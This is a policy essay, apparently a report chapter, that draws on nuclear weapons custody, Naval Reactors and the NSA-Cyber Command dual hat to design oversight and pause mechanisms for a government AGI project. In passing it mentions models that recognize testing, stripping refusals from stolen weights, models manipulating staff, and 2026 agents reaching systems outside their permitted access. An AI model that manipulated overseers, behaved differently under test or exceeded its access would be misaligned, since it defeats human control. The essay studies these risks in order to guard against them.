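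Torges groups the nuclear safeguards under three aims. "Integrity of command" means the force acts only on genuine orders, which requires cryptographic authentication and secure communications. "Containment" limits how much of the force any one commander or system can reach, and avoids weaknesses common to all its parts. "Soundness of command" checks the orders of the person at the top, either by requiring a second party to approve them or by having subordinates refuse them on narrow grounds such as illegality.

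He expects leaders to welcome integrity and containment because these protect a commander's own control from hackers and faulty systems. He expects them to resist soundness because it constrains the commander, who usually has to agree before anyone can introduce it.

American nuclear history fits this prediction fairly well. Presidents approved locks, paired crews and authentication codes for everyone below them, but none accepted a second key for the president. However, leaders sometimes accept limits that will also bind their rivals. A president who expects to lose the next election might prefer a two-party rule to giving an opponent sole control of an AGI system. Congress would have the best chance of passing such a rule before the system worked, when nobody knew who would be president once it did.

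A breach may be harder to contain with AI than with missiles. The military can give each missile squadron its own codes, so a thief who obtains one set can't fire the rest. A thousand copies of one model have the same flaws, so an input that fools one will probably fool the others. A project could reduce this risk by using different models for different parts of the force, but it would have to train and test each one, and models trained on similar data might still fail in similar ways.

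Developers might train the AI system to refuse manifestly illegal orders, but a leader who disliked the refusals could order the developers to remove that training. The refusals would check the leader only if the rule about changes required someone else's approval to alter them.

### Where the nuclear template fits badly

Maness (2026), a former nuclear-command officer, argues in *Nuclear Weapons Policy Taught Us How to Control Existential Technology* for applying authenticated orders and dual control to AI, though he concedes that people can copy model weights. Gibbons, who is more skeptical, argues in a September 2026 critique that analysts have paid too little attention to three parts of the nuclear comparison: command and control, safety, and the idea of a new Manhattan Project. She wants the government to gain time to deal with the many different threats from advanced AI.

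On command and control, Gibbons finds the analogy useful only for showing the danger of giving enormous responsibility to single individuals. She compares the president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons with the power of chief executives such as Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to release a model. The comparison fails because a president's launch order could kill millions of people within about half an hour, while a released model does harm later, when other people use it for malicious purposes. A rule governing the release would not control what those people do afterward.

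Her point also applies to a military project, even though her examples are company executives and the project might never release its model to the public. A defense secretary who approved the model for one command would be responsible for thousands of later uses that nobody had described in advance.

Nuclear weapons are used far less often than AI models, and this difference affects nearly every control device. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so a lock that adds two minutes does little harm. A model is useful only if it runs constantly. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial models, reached 1.5 million users in six months, according to War on the Rocks. If each user sent ten requests a day, key-holders would have to approve 15 million requests daily.

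People who approve too many things stop checking them. Military Times' *The military’s fabled ‘human in the loop’ for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) gives the example of the Therac-25, a 1980s radiation therapy machine. It often halted with error messages that explained little, and operators had to press a key to continue. Some did this dozens or hundreds of times a day, so pressing the key stopped being a real check. The machine's software flaws led to six overdoses, three of them fatal.

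Key-holders for an AGI system would therefore have to approve limits in advance rather than approve each action. They might allow one command to use the model for cyber defense on a named network for thirty days. Software would enforce those limits, and inspectors would read the logs. This is closer to predelegation than to a lock, and it has the same weakness as predelegation, because a commander or the model could misjudge whether a new situation falls within the permission.

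Copying is a more serious problem. A permissive action link is part of the weapon, so a thief who steals the bomb also takes the lock. A model's controls are mostly in the computers and software around it. Someone who copies the unencrypted weights escapes those controls and can retrain the model to remove its refusals. Encryption protects weights in storage, but the computers have to decrypt them to run the model, so a model that runs all day gives a thief more opportunities than one kept in storage. The thief would still need enough computers to run the model, which a government might be able to obtain.

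Theft also changes the key-holder calculation. Suppose that, apart from any misuse by the officials, there is a 1 percent chance each year that someone steals the weights. Under the three-key rule, the combined risk of misuse or theft is about 1.1 percent. Requiring all five keys would lower that risk only to 1.0 percent, but would cut the chance of carrying out a lawful order from 99.1 to 59 percent. Once the rule requires three independent officials, the project would gain more from guarding the weights better than from requiring another key.

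## Military stewardship of dangerous technology: nuclear weapons units and Naval Reactors

Guarding an AGI model's weights would be repetitive daily work, and some of the people doing it would get bored, hurried or careless. The American military has faced this problem with nuclear technology since the 1940s, and its record varies widely. An Air Force bomber wing lost track of six warheads, but Naval Reactors, the office in charge of the reactors on the Navy's submarines and aircraft carriers, has one of the best safety records of any organization handling dangerous machinery.

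### The flight from Minot to Barksdale

In August 2007 the Air Force was moving cruise missiles from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. Crews at Minot removed the nuclear warheads, and B-52 bombers flew the missiles south with a pylon of six under each wing.

The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) explains how warheads got onto one of these flights. Staff at Minot decided to replace one of the two scheduled pylons with another whose parts were closer to expiring. They changed the movement plan but not the internal documents that crews worked from, so a crew went to collect the original pylon, which still had its six warheads. That crew was supposed to check every weapon in the storage building first, which takes about 45 minutes, but did not do so properly. The convoy crew, the aircraft's crew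 chief and the flight crew were each supposed to check again, but none did. On August 30 the bomber flew to Louisiana, where Barksdale's convoy crew followed the procedure and found the warheads, which had been out of proper custody for about 36 hours.

The checks had been weakening for years. Minot had once marked pylons of unarmed missiles with orange cones and placards on several sides, but by 2007 it used a single sheet of paper. To save time, convoy crews hitched up the trailer during the first check. The Air Force had stopped requiring a signed record of serial numbers each time bomber weapons changed hands, and some airmen didn't think "verify" meant they had to look. Nobody above the base had reviewed the changes to its routines. Inspectors also missed them, partly because an inspection might require a unit to prepare only one aircraft. General Larry Welch, who led the board's review,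 told senators that the inspections had become too limited, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Inspections Lacking*.

Four checks are much safer when they are independent. If each group overlooks a warhead one time in ten (an invented figure), four independent groups will all overlook it once in 10,000 times. But suppose the later groups trust the first, and each overlooks the warhead nine times in ten when the first group has. All four will then overlook it about 7 percent of the time (0.1 × 0.9³). An AGI project with four safety reviews would have the same problem if each team assumed that the team before it had checked thoroughly.

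The Defense Science Board traced these lapses to a loss of attention after the Cold War. In 1990 a four-star general ran a command devoted to nuclear forces. By 2007 its successor, US Strategic Command, had seven other missions, including space and missile defense. The most senior officer there who worked on nuclear matters every day held a rank equal to lieutenant colonel. B-52 crews and weapons handlers typically estimated that they spent 5 to 20 percent of their time on the nuclear mission. One aircraft commander told the board, "The nuclear mission is all about procedures; the conventional mission is about operational results." Expert panels had warned the Pentagon about this decline in 1995, 1998 and 2006.

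In October 2007 the Air Force relieved three commanders: Colonel Bruce Emig, who led the bomb wing at Minot; Cynthia Lundell, who led its maintenance group; and Colonel Todd Westhauser, who led an operations group at Barksdale. DVIDS's *Air Force Relieves Commanders Involved in Nuclear Weapons Incident* notes that Emig and Lundell had taken command only that June. Although they were responsible for what happened under their command, most of the decline had occurred before they took over.

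### Taiwan and Malmstrom

In 2006 the US military mistakenly sent Taiwan four nose-cone assemblies for Minuteman nuclear missiles instead of the helicopter batteries Taiwan had ordered. The assemblies contained warhead fuzes but no nuclear material. American officials did not realize what had happened until March 2008.

Defense Secretary Robert Gates assigned the investigation to Admiral Kirkland Donald, the director of Naval Reactors. Donald found that the Air Force's nuclear standards had been declining for years without effective oversight from its leaders. In June 2008 Gates removed the Air Force's civilian secretary, Michael Wynne, and its chief of staff, General Michael Moseley. He then appointed the Task Force on Nuclear Weapons Management, which blamed an erosion of focus, expertise, readiness, resources and discipline. That October the Air Force announced a new Global Strike Command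 to control all its nuclear bombers and missiles, as The Black Vault's *Bent Spear* recounts.

*The Minot Investigations*, from the Federation of American Scientists, argues that the task force drifted from fixing the handling of weapons to promoting nuclear weapons in general, partly because Gates had also asked it to strengthen confidence in the American deterrent. Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had the same conflict between overseeing a program and promoting it.

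The reorganization also did not prevent the next failure. In January 2014 the Air Force disclosed that missile launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had shared answers to a monthly knowledge test, some of them by text message. Investigators had found the cheating while looking into illegal drug use. The Air Force first implicated 34 officers and later 92, about half of the base's launch officers. In March it removed nine commanders, and the colonel in charge of the missile wing resigned.

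The Air Force's review attributed the cheating at Malmstrom to the way commanders used the test. Officers needed 90 percent to pass, but they believed that only perfect scores would earn them promotion, which gave them a reason to hide the weaknesses the test was meant to reveal. Lack of focus cannot explain the cheating. The Defense Science Board had found in 2007 that the missile force was still tightly focused on its nuclear mission, and the force had since come under a command created for nuclear work.

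An AGI project could make the same mistake by rewarding teams for clean safety results. If a team's bonus or computing time depended on reporting no failures, staff would have a reason to run easier tests. It would be better to reward people for finding faults and to have someone outside the team set the tests.

### How Naval Reactors works

Hyman Rickover, then a Navy captain, went to the laboratory at Oak Ridge after World War II to learn reactor technology. By 1949 he ran the Navy's nuclear power branch and also held a position at the Atomic Energy Commission. His first submarine reactor went to sea in USS *Nautilus* in 1955.

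Rickover interviewed every officer who applied and rejected many of them. He thought reactor operators had to understand why a procedure worked as well as how to follow it. Naval Reactors, officially the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (2025), reports that officers now spend 24 weeks on graduate-level theory and another 24 learning to operate a real reactor under supervision. They have to qualify again when they reach their ship. To become an engineering officer, they must pass an examination that headquarters runs, and every officer must complete a course there before commanding a nuclear ship.

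Naval Reactors separates technical authority from operational command. A fleet commander decides where a submarine goes and what it does, but headquarters engineers make all major technical decisions about the reactor, including its operating procedures. An admiral who needs the submarine tomorrow therefore can't approve a shortcut in reactor maintenance. Headquarters also has its own representatives at laboratories, shipyards and major contractors.

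A 1982 order by President Reagan still governs Naval Reactors. Congress gave it the force of law in 1984, and the U.S. Code's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2025) says it remains in force "until changed by law", so a president cannot cancel it alone. One director heads the office's units in the Navy and the Energy Department. The director may be an officer or a civilian but must have a technical background and experience in naval nuclear propulsion. The term is eight years, unless the Navy and Energy secretaries agree to shorten or extend it.

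The director of Naval Reactors reports to the Navy's senior officer but also has direct access to the Secretary of the Navy, the Secretary of Energy, and everyone who supervises, operates or maintains a naval reactor. Ship captains report reactor problems directly to headquarters as well as to their own superiors, so a fleet commander can't keep a fault from the director.

Admiral William Houston, the current director of Naval Reactors, is a serving officer, but he appeared as an Energy Department official when he asked senators for money in April 2026 (Houston, 2026, *Statement of Admiral William Houston*).

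### The record and its critics

As of December 2024, the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program operated 97 reactors, more than the number of US commercial power reactors. It had accumulated over 7,600 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year) and 177 million miles at sea. *Texas Panhandle Native Retires as Navy Master Chief*, an August 2025 Navy article printed in The Canadian Record, puts these totals at 7,700 and 178 million. Jill Hruby, then head of the nuclear security agency that includes the program, called its safety record "near flawless" in her speech *NNSA Administrator Jill Hruby at Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program 75th Anniversary*.

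All of these figures and judgments come from the program or from officials connected with it. Much of the technical detail is secret, so outsiders have limited means of checking these claims. The director both writes and enforces the safety standards. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses commercial reactors, may review naval designs but does not license them. The program has some reason to be strict with itself, because a serious accident could close foreign ports to its ships, but the program could still hide smaller problems.

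Some problems in the Navy's nuclear program have become public. In October 2007, less than two months after the Minot flight, the Navy removed the captain of the submarine *Hampton* because sailors had skipped checks on the reactor's cooling water and falsified the records. In February 2014, weeks after the news from Malmstrom, the Navy disclosed that instructors at its reactor training site in Charleston, South Carolina, had been cheating on a qualification exam. The cheating had gone on for at least seven years, and the Navy expelled at least 34 sailors. Investigators learned of the cheating from a sailor who had been offered the answers, which suggests that the culture Rickover wanted was partly working.

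Strict reactor safety can also conflict with other kinds of safety. The submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard. The Navy's inquiry concluded that a burst pipe had probably let in seawater and that the reactor had shut down, which left the crew without enough power to reach the surface. The Navy later changed its procedures so that crews could restart a reactor faster.

Rickover himself is a bigger problem for civilian control. He led the program for more than 33 years. When the Navy tried to retire him in the 1950s, his supporters in Congress got him promoted instead, and he used those allies against his superiors for decades. Navy Secretary John Lehman forced him out in 1982, when he was 82. Three years later Lehman censured him for accepting gifts worth tens of thousands of dollars from General Dynamics, a company that built his submarines.

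In Feaver's terms, Rickover did excellent work toward functional goals but had little reason to fear punishment, because his superiors needed his expertise and Congress protected him. The head of an AGI project could become just as hard to dismiss. The eight-year term was a sensible response. It gives a director some independence from admirals and prevents another 33-year tenure, but it can outlast a president. A president who lost confidence in the director would have to get both secretaries to end the appointment.

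### Two theories of accidents

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, compared two explanations of such records in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). High-reliability theory came largely from researchers at Berkeley who studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power plants. They thought an organization could run dangerous technology with almost no serious accidents if it met four conditions. Its leaders had to put safety first. Several people or devices had to be able to catch each error. Staff at lower levels had to have the authority and training to act on their own, within a strong shared culture. The organization also had to keep learning from mistakes and simulations.

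The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity means that the parts can affect each other in ways nobody expected, and tight coupling means that one failure leads to the next too quickly for operators to intervene. Good management makes such accidents rarer but can't prevent them all, and extra safety devices can make the system harder to understand.

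Sagan tested both theories on American nuclear weapons. He considered this an easy case for high-reliability theory, because a military can select, isolate and discipline its members. As that theory would predict, there had been no accidental nuclear detonation, but he found a long series of near misses that fit Perrow's theory better. During the Cuban Missile Crisis in October 1962, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing a fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off sabotage alarms at nearby bases. The alarm at Volk Field in Wisconsin was meant to protect the weapons, but it was wired wrongly and sent pilots running to nuclear-armed fighters. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them from taking off.

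Sagan added organizational politics to Perrow's argument. Commanders care about readiness, budgets and careers as well as safety, so people who make errors hide them, and secrecy keeps others from learning from them. Malmstrom fits this account closely. Minot fits it too, although work in a storage building is not especially complex or fast, because the crews there relied on each other's checks.

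A defender of high-reliability theory could point to Naval Reactors, which meets all four conditions fairly well. Perrow's followers could reply that the office has avoided the dangerous kind of system. According to the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program, its reactors are small, relatively uncomplicated and inherently stable, and they can respond to sudden changes without immediate action by the operators. They are therefore less tightly coupled than a system that needs a correct decision within seconds. The program has also kept to one basic design, the pressurized-water reactor, apart from a reactor cooled by liquid metal that it tried in the submarine *Seawolf* in 1957. Seapower's *Naval Reactors Celebrates 75 Years* counts only 33 core designs among the program's 273 reactor plants.

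Applied to an AGI project, high-reliability theory predicts accidents would be very rare if leaders funded safety work, tested models in several independent ways, let junior staff stop work and studied every failure. Normal accident theory predicts a serious accident would eventually happen anyway. AI agents that write code, train other models and check each other's output would interact in ways nobody had planned, and could act faster than people could respond. Using one model to monitor another would add a safeguard but also add complexity.

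Normal accident theory seems the better guide to a project racing a rival, because a race encourages people to remove the delays that give them time to intervene. But managers can partly choose how tightly coupled the project is. They could require a day's wait between a test result and the next training stage, keep the training computers disconnected from outside networks, and limit how many agents work together. These steps would work largely because they would slow the project down.

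In 2026, agents at OpenAI and Anthropic reached outside systems that their developers had not meant them to enter. These warnings give overseers real cases to study if the companies report them honestly, but they do not show that a catastrophe is inevitable.

### What an AGI project could copy

| Feature of Naval Reactors | Version for an AGI project | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Operators qualify on a real reactor before going to sea | Staff qualify on an isolated model before working on the main one | Nobody can fully explain why a model acts as it does |
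| Headquarters sets technical limits, and fleet commanders use the ships | A technical office sets limits on training and use, and another command uses the model | Commanders will ask for exceptions in a crisis |
| The director serves eight years | The head of the technical office serves a fixed term | The project might finish its work within the first term |
| Faults go directly to headquarters | Staff report faults to the technical office and an outside board | Staff may fear losing their clearances |
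| Engineers test a new design on land | Developers try each method on a small model first | A larger model may behave in new ways |

The project should not regulate itself. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, which draws on interviews with AI safety experts, proposes a civilian board of technical experts instead. Congress would give the board legal authority to stop a training run or a deployment. Developers would have to make a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is acceptably safe. They would make one before training, after the first stage of training, before using the model inside the project, and whenever they wanted to give it more access. A supermajority of the board would have to approve each step.

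The paper also recommends letting any member of the technical staff halt a training run immediately, much as Toyota's factory workers can stop a production line. The staff member would ask a designated senior colleague to carry out the pause. That colleague would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Longer pauses would need approval from higher officials, and the board would make the final decision. A quick review by senior officials would limit what a saboteur could do with the power to halt training.

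Staff who disagreed over slower-moving dangers would have a dissent channel modeled on one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where a three-person panel from outside the dissenter's chain of command reviews the complaint. A representative could present the case to keep the dissenter anonymous. The teams that estimated risks would be separate from those that managed them, so that people under pressure to continue would not also calculate how dangerous continuing was.

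These proposals would address the kinds of faults that staff at Minot or Malmstrom might have noticed but not reported. They are less convincing on civilian control. The president could order a halt, but the board would decide whether training resumed, so unelected experts could block a decision by an elected leader. To limit this, the paper confines the board to technical safety and leaves strategy to others, though it notes that the line between the two is not always clear. Congress could preserve the president's final say, even when the president is wrong, by allowing a written override of the board with immediate notice to congressional leaders.

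Pentagon policy in 2026 was moving away from independent technical approval. The department's January AI strategy created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive testing, contracting and hiring requirements not set by statute. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, consider much of this work overdue but insufficient. They note that a presidential memorandum in June made the reliability and controllability of AI one of its four pillars but assigned no office or money to it. The memorandum also repeated the Pentagon's 30-day deadline for deploying new models.

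At Minot, crews had dropped checks without asking anyone above the base. The Barrier Removal Board waives checks openly and with civilian approval, which is better for civilian control. But each waiver could look reasonable while the combined effect went unnoticed, as happened with nuclear weapons after 1990. The board cannot waive requirements set by law, which shows why the legal status of Naval Reactors matters. If Congress wrote an AGI safety office's powers into law, the Pentagon could not waive them to meet a deadline.

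### Understood reactors and unpredictable models

The greatest difference between Naval Reactors and an AGI project is how well the underlying science is understood. When Rickover began, physicists already understood how a chain reaction worked, and his task was to build a reactor that would fit inside a submarine. Engineers can calculate how a reactor will respond when a pump fails, then build a prototype and compare the results. AI developers cannot yet fully predict what a model will be able to do before they train it, or how it will behave in a situation they have not tested. Some models can also recognize when they are being tested, which a reactor cannot do.

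Even the Navy's long record is limited evidence of safety by itself. If no serious accident has happened in 7,600 reactor-years, a standard statistical rule gives 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below 3 in 7,600, or about one in 2,500 per reactor-year. According to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, American regulators expect designers of commercial reactors to show a risk of large core meltdowns below one in 10,000 years. Experience alone could not establish that figure for naval reactors, so engineers have to rely on calculations about how the plant can fail.

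An AGI project would have neither a long record nor reliable calculations, because its first model at a new scale would have no operating history and data from smaller models might be misleading. The paper acknowledges that developers cannot yet write complete safety cases for systems much more advanced than today's, and concludes that the project would probably have to pause. A director with Rickover's standards would probably agree, since Rickover would not have sent a crew to sea with a reactor that its designers could not explain.

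## One commander for two organizations: NSA and US Cyber Command

One four-star officer directs the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and builds tools for breaking into networks, and also leads US Cyber Command, which can attack with the same tools. This "dual-hat" arrangement puts the people who build hacking tools and the people who use them under one commander, whereas Naval Reactors keeps the engineers who set a reactor's limits apart from the admirals who use the ship. An AGI project might adopt a dual-hat arrangement because the people building the model and the people using it would need to work closely together.

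### A temporary measure that stayed

In a 2022 essay, the political scientists Harknett and Blessing trace the shared leadership of the NSA and Cyber Command to 2004, when the NSA's director also took charge of a small military unit for network warfare. Defense Secretary Robert Gates ordered the creation of Cyber Command in 2009. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, explains in *The Evolution of CYBERCOM* (2017) that the new command had few people or tools of its own, so in 2010 President Obama put the NSA's director in charge of it to get it running quickly. Most observers expected the two roles to be separated once the command had matured, the law professor Robert Chesney writes in *Ending the “Dual-Hat” Arrangement for NSA and Cyber Command?* (2020). In 2017 President Trump ordered that Cyber Command become a full combatant command, but the NSA's director continued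 to lead it.

The two organizations work under different parts of the US Code. The NSA gathers intelligence under Title 50 and also protects the government's most sensitive information systems. Cyber Command conducts military operations under Title 10, which include defending the Pentagon's networks and disrupting an enemy's. The officer who leads both has two civilian superiors, the defense secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to Infobae's *La Agencia de Seguridad Nacional de Estados Unidos inicia una histórica reestructuración* (2026).

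Congress similarly divides its oversight between the armed services and intelligence committees. Breaking into a foreign network can be spying or preparation for an attack, and the code may be nearly the same for both. The legal label the shared head chooses could therefore affect which committee hears about the operation.

### One flaw, two uses

Suppose NSA hackers find a flaw in the software of a server that a hostile group uses for its messages and propaganda. The NSA wants to keep reading the messages. Cyber Command wants to use the flaw to shut the server down, which would end the spying and probably reveal that someone had broken in. The government could also tell the software's maker about the flaw, which would protect Americans who use the same software but might prevent both the spying and the shutdown.

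NSA analysts tell the shared head what intelligence they would lose if Cyber Command attacked a group, and Cyber Command planners explain what the attack would achieve. The head decides, perhaps the same afternoon, and both staffs have to comply. If the defense secretary has already authorized operations against the group, the secretary may never learn that the analysts objected.

If NSA and Cyber Command had separate heads, a dispute over whether to attack a target or spy on it would go to the defense secretary "and/or" the director of national intelligence, in GAO's words. Chesney (2017), in *Separating NSA and CYBERCOM?*, points out that each of these civilians has an interest in the outcome. The secretary might favor attacking, and the director might favor spying. A committee could vote, but it would need someone neutral, such as the national security adviser, to break ties.

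Chesney expects Cyber Command to win most of these disputes if there is no agreed procedure for resolving them. An attack ends the NSA's collection from the server, while continued collection leaves Cyber Command free to attack later. The NSA can prevent an attack only by noticing the plan in time and persuading someone above Cyber Command to stop it.

The right choice depends on estimates that civilians could usefully question. To use invented numbers, let the intelligence be worth 1 a month, with a 5 percent chance each month that the group discovers the intrusion. The access then lasts 20 months on average and is worth about 20. An attack is worth 30 if the server stays down but only 5 if the group replaces it within days. If *p* is the chance that the server stays down, attacking is better when

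30*p* + 5(1 − *p*) > 20,

or when *p* is above 60 percent. A shared head who is too optimistic about *p* will attack too often, and a secretary who sees only the final plan won't know that anyone doubted the estimate.

In 2016, as Defense Secretary Ashton Carter pressed for more cyberattacks on the Islamic State, Pentagon officials came to believe that Admiral Michael Rogers, who then headed both NSA and Cyber Command, favored spying too much. Chesney (2017), in *Should NSA and CYBERCOM Split?*, reports that Cyber Command ran a large operation late that year, but that the group's sites and channels reappeared almost as quickly as the attacks took them down. Rogers may therefore have been right to give intelligence so much weight. The CIA, the State Department and the FBI also objected to attacking servers in other countries without telling those governments. Rogers could resolve a conflict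 between his own two organizations but not one with other departments, and the National Security Council took weeks to settle the matter.

### Speed and shared tools

The main argument for the arrangement is that spying and attacking in cyberspace are hard to separate. Harknett and Blessing argue that both require continuous access to foreign networks and that rivals such as Russia and China barely distinguish between them. An officer who commands both organizations can move people and tools between the two tasks without negotiating. Harknett and Blessing also say the shared leadership made it easier to build a joint task force on Russia with the FBI, the CIA and the Department of Homeland Security. Harknett had been a scholar-in-residence at both organizations, so he knew them well but was not a detached observer.

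A shared commander also discourages the two organizations from withholding resources from each other. In 2013 Obama was close to splitting the posts, but General Keith Alexander, who held both, was among the officials who argued that the NSA might withhold resources from Cyber Command if he did, according to a Washington Post account quoted by Security Affairs. Senior leaders in each organization can also see how the other develops and tests its tools. FCW's *Should NSA and CyberCom split?* (2017) quotes GAO's finding that the organizations would have to formalize this cooperation if they were separated.

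The best civilian-control argument for having one commander is accountability. When an operation goes wrong, the president has one officer to question, and that officer cannot blame the head of the other organization.

### Too much for one person

The job may be too large for one person. The NSA has more than 30,000 employees, and Cyber Command directs forces from four armed services. The Cipher Brief's *Now Is the Time to Split NSA and CYBERCOM* compares the shared head to past CIA directors who were also supposed to lead the other intelligence agencies but had little time for them. An overloaded head would leave many decisions to deputies, which weakens the claim that one person is accountable.

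The shared leader also has a conflict of interest. Other combatant commands need the NSA's help too, and GAO heard concerns that Cyber Command might get preference. Using the NSA's tools more often also makes an enemy more likely to discover them. That risk was prominent in 2017, after a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published stolen NSA tools and hackers used one in two destructive worldwide attacks. Chesney replies that Cyber Command borrowed the tools because it lacked its own, and would have needed them under any leader. He also cautions that GAO collected only the Defense Department's views on the arrangement and barely consulted the intelligence agencies.

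Some critics have feared from the start that the combined post gives one officer too much power, as Swaney (2023) recounts. That officer controls much of what civilians know about a foreign threat and many of the means of responding to it, and so could exaggerate the threat to gain authority to act on it.

Sharing a commander also makes it harder for disagreements between the two organizations to reach civilian officials. If each organization had its own head, two heads who disagreed would have to explain themselves to a civilian, and each would have a reason to expose the weaknesses in the other's case. Under a shared head, an NSA analyst who loses an argument would have to bypass her own boss to continue it.

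### Congress's conditions for a split

By 2016 Obama wanted to separate the posts, with the support of Carter and the director of national intelligence. Congress feared that Cyber Command was not ready. Section 1642 of the fiscal 2017 defense authorization act allows a split only after the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs jointly certify that it poses no unacceptable risk to Cyber Command's effectiveness. They must also certify six conditions, two of which Congress tightened in the fiscal 2020 act:

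- Each organization has enough operational infrastructure for its own missions.
- Systems exist for planning and conducting military cyber operations and for keeping them from interfering with other work.
- The available tools, weapons and means of access are sufficient, and Cyber Command can acquire or develop its own.
- Cyber Command's operations have the means to collect intelligence and prepare the ground for an attack.
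- The military can train cyber personnel, test capabilities and rehearse missions.
- The teams that carry out operations are fully ready and have shown that they can perform the Pentagon's cyber missions.

In his *Statement on Signing the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2017*, Obama (2016) objected that Congress should leave such decisions to the executive branch. Chesney thought a determined administration could meet the original conditions fairly easily because most were so general.

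The joint certification is unusual because it gives an officer a veto over a civilian secretary. In December 2020, in the last weeks of Trump's first term, Acting Defense Secretary Christopher Miller pushed to split the two organizations. The split needed the signature of General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and it did not happen. The rule is awkward by Kohn's standard, even if Milley's caution was wise, but an elected Congress wrote it. A president willing to replace the chairman, as Trump did in 2025, could probably obtain the signature.

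In 2022 the defense secretary and the director of national intelligence sponsored a review involving General Joseph Dunford, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. According to General Timothy Haugh, who later led both organizations, the review found that separate leaders would make protecting the country "more costly and less decisive". Swaney reports that Dunford argued strongly for the benefits of a single commander but made no formal recommendation. Haugh had an obvious interest in interpreting the review favorably. The Congressional Research Service has suggested that Congress consider a study independent of the two departments.

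### Haugh's dismissal and his successor

On April 4, 2025, the Pentagon announced that Haugh was no longer in either post. His dismissal shows that civilians can, within a day, remove even an officer with this much power. But because the administration gave no public reason, his successors cannot tell what conduct it meant to punish, and they may become reluctant to give unwelcome advice.

The dismissal also left both organizations without a permanent head. Lieutenant General William Hartman was acting head of both for about eleven months. In March 2026 the Senate confirmed Joshua Rudd by 71 votes to 29, according to ExecutiveGov's *Lt. Gen. Joshua Rudd Confirmed as USCYBERCOM, NSA Leader*. Rudd had been deputy commander of US forces in the Indo-Pacific region and had spent much of his career in special operations. He told senators that he would rely on the staff's expertise, so what his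 subordinates choose to tell him matters a great deal.

MeriTalk's *Rudd Vows Review of NSA-CYBERCOM Tie* reports that Rudd, at his January hearing, called the dual-hat arrangement "a very effective construct" but promised to keep reviewing it. The defense act for fiscal 2026 had already made it harder to split the two roles by barring the Pentagon from spending money to reduce the Cyber Command commander's responsibilities or authorities. Rudd still headed both organizations in mid-September 2026.

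Rudd began reorganizing the NSA that month. *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* (Matishak, 2026) reports that one of the new centers is for AI, and that the effect on relations with Cyber Command was unclear in September. *NGA official takes top AI job at Cyber Command* (Graham, 2026) reports that Cyber Command has its own top AI official, Ronzelle Green. If the two AI offices disagree about how to use a model, Rudd is the first person up the chain of command with authority over both.

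### Mythos at the NSA

In April 2026, while the Pentagon was trying to ban Anthropic's products, the NSA was using the company's most powerful model, Mythos Preview. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) first reported this, citing two unnamed sources. One said other parts of the department were using the model too. Anthropic had limited Mythos to about 40 organizations because it considered the model's hacking abilities too dangerous for wider release. Axios could not establish how the NSA was using it, and Reuters could not immediately verify the story (*National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports*, 2026).

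*U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), an August news article, reports that senior NSA officials argued they would find it much harder to find and fix weaknesses in the Pentagon's own systems without Mythos. The government was also testing whether the model could break into well-protected foreign networks. A recently departed official said that stopping would have amounted to "unilateral disarmament".

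According to the article, the NSA was still allowed to use Anthropic's products, so the agency was probably not defying Defense Secretary Hegseth. If he had not known about the NSA's use of them, Feaver would call it shirking, however useful the work was. The White House had also begun negotiating with Anthropic over government access to Mythos, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). Whether or not Hegseth knew, the NSA had the model despite the ban, and its senior officials argued that their work would be much harder without it.

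Mythos could also make it harder for the shared commander to decide whether to use each flaw for spying, use it for an attack, or have it repaired. One officer can weigh a few important flaws a week. If a model finds thousands, he will have to delegate most of those decisions, perhaps to other software, and the advantage of having one accountable person will shrink.

### Three designs for an AGI command

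The government could copy the dual hat for an AGI project, appoint separate heads who both report to the defense secretary, or give development to a civilian agency and let the military use the result. In each case, suppose the laboratory's testers have found a serious defect and the military wants the model this month.

| Design | Who sees the dispute | Who can stop the deployment |
|---|---|---|
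| One head for development and use | The shared head and both staffs; the secretary only if someone tells him | The shared head, the secretary or the president |
| Separate heads under the defense secretary | Both heads and the secretary | The laboratory director until the secretary decides; then the secretary or the president |
| Civilian developer and military user | Both heads, two cabinet secretaries, their committees in Congress and, if the secretaries disagree, the president | The civilian agency until the president decides; the defense secretary or the president at any time |

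When one officer heads both organizations, the testers and the military planners all report to someone who wants results. He can stop the deployment, but nobody below him can make him delay it. His superiors may not hear about the defect unless a tester risks her career to tell them. If he reports to two civilians, as Rudd does, each may also assume that the other is watching him.

Separate heads under the secretary would bring the dispute to a civilian, but only if the laboratory director can hold the model back. Chesney's point about the NSA applies here, because a commander who already has the weights can deploy the model before anyone hears the objection. No new version should therefore leave the laboratory until both heads sign or the secretary overrules one of them in writing. The secretary would need help, since he has little time and is responsible for winning wars as well as for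 safety. According to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*, the committee's defense bill for fiscal 2027 would create an under secretary for cyber, information and networks. A similar official could hear disputes over AGI.

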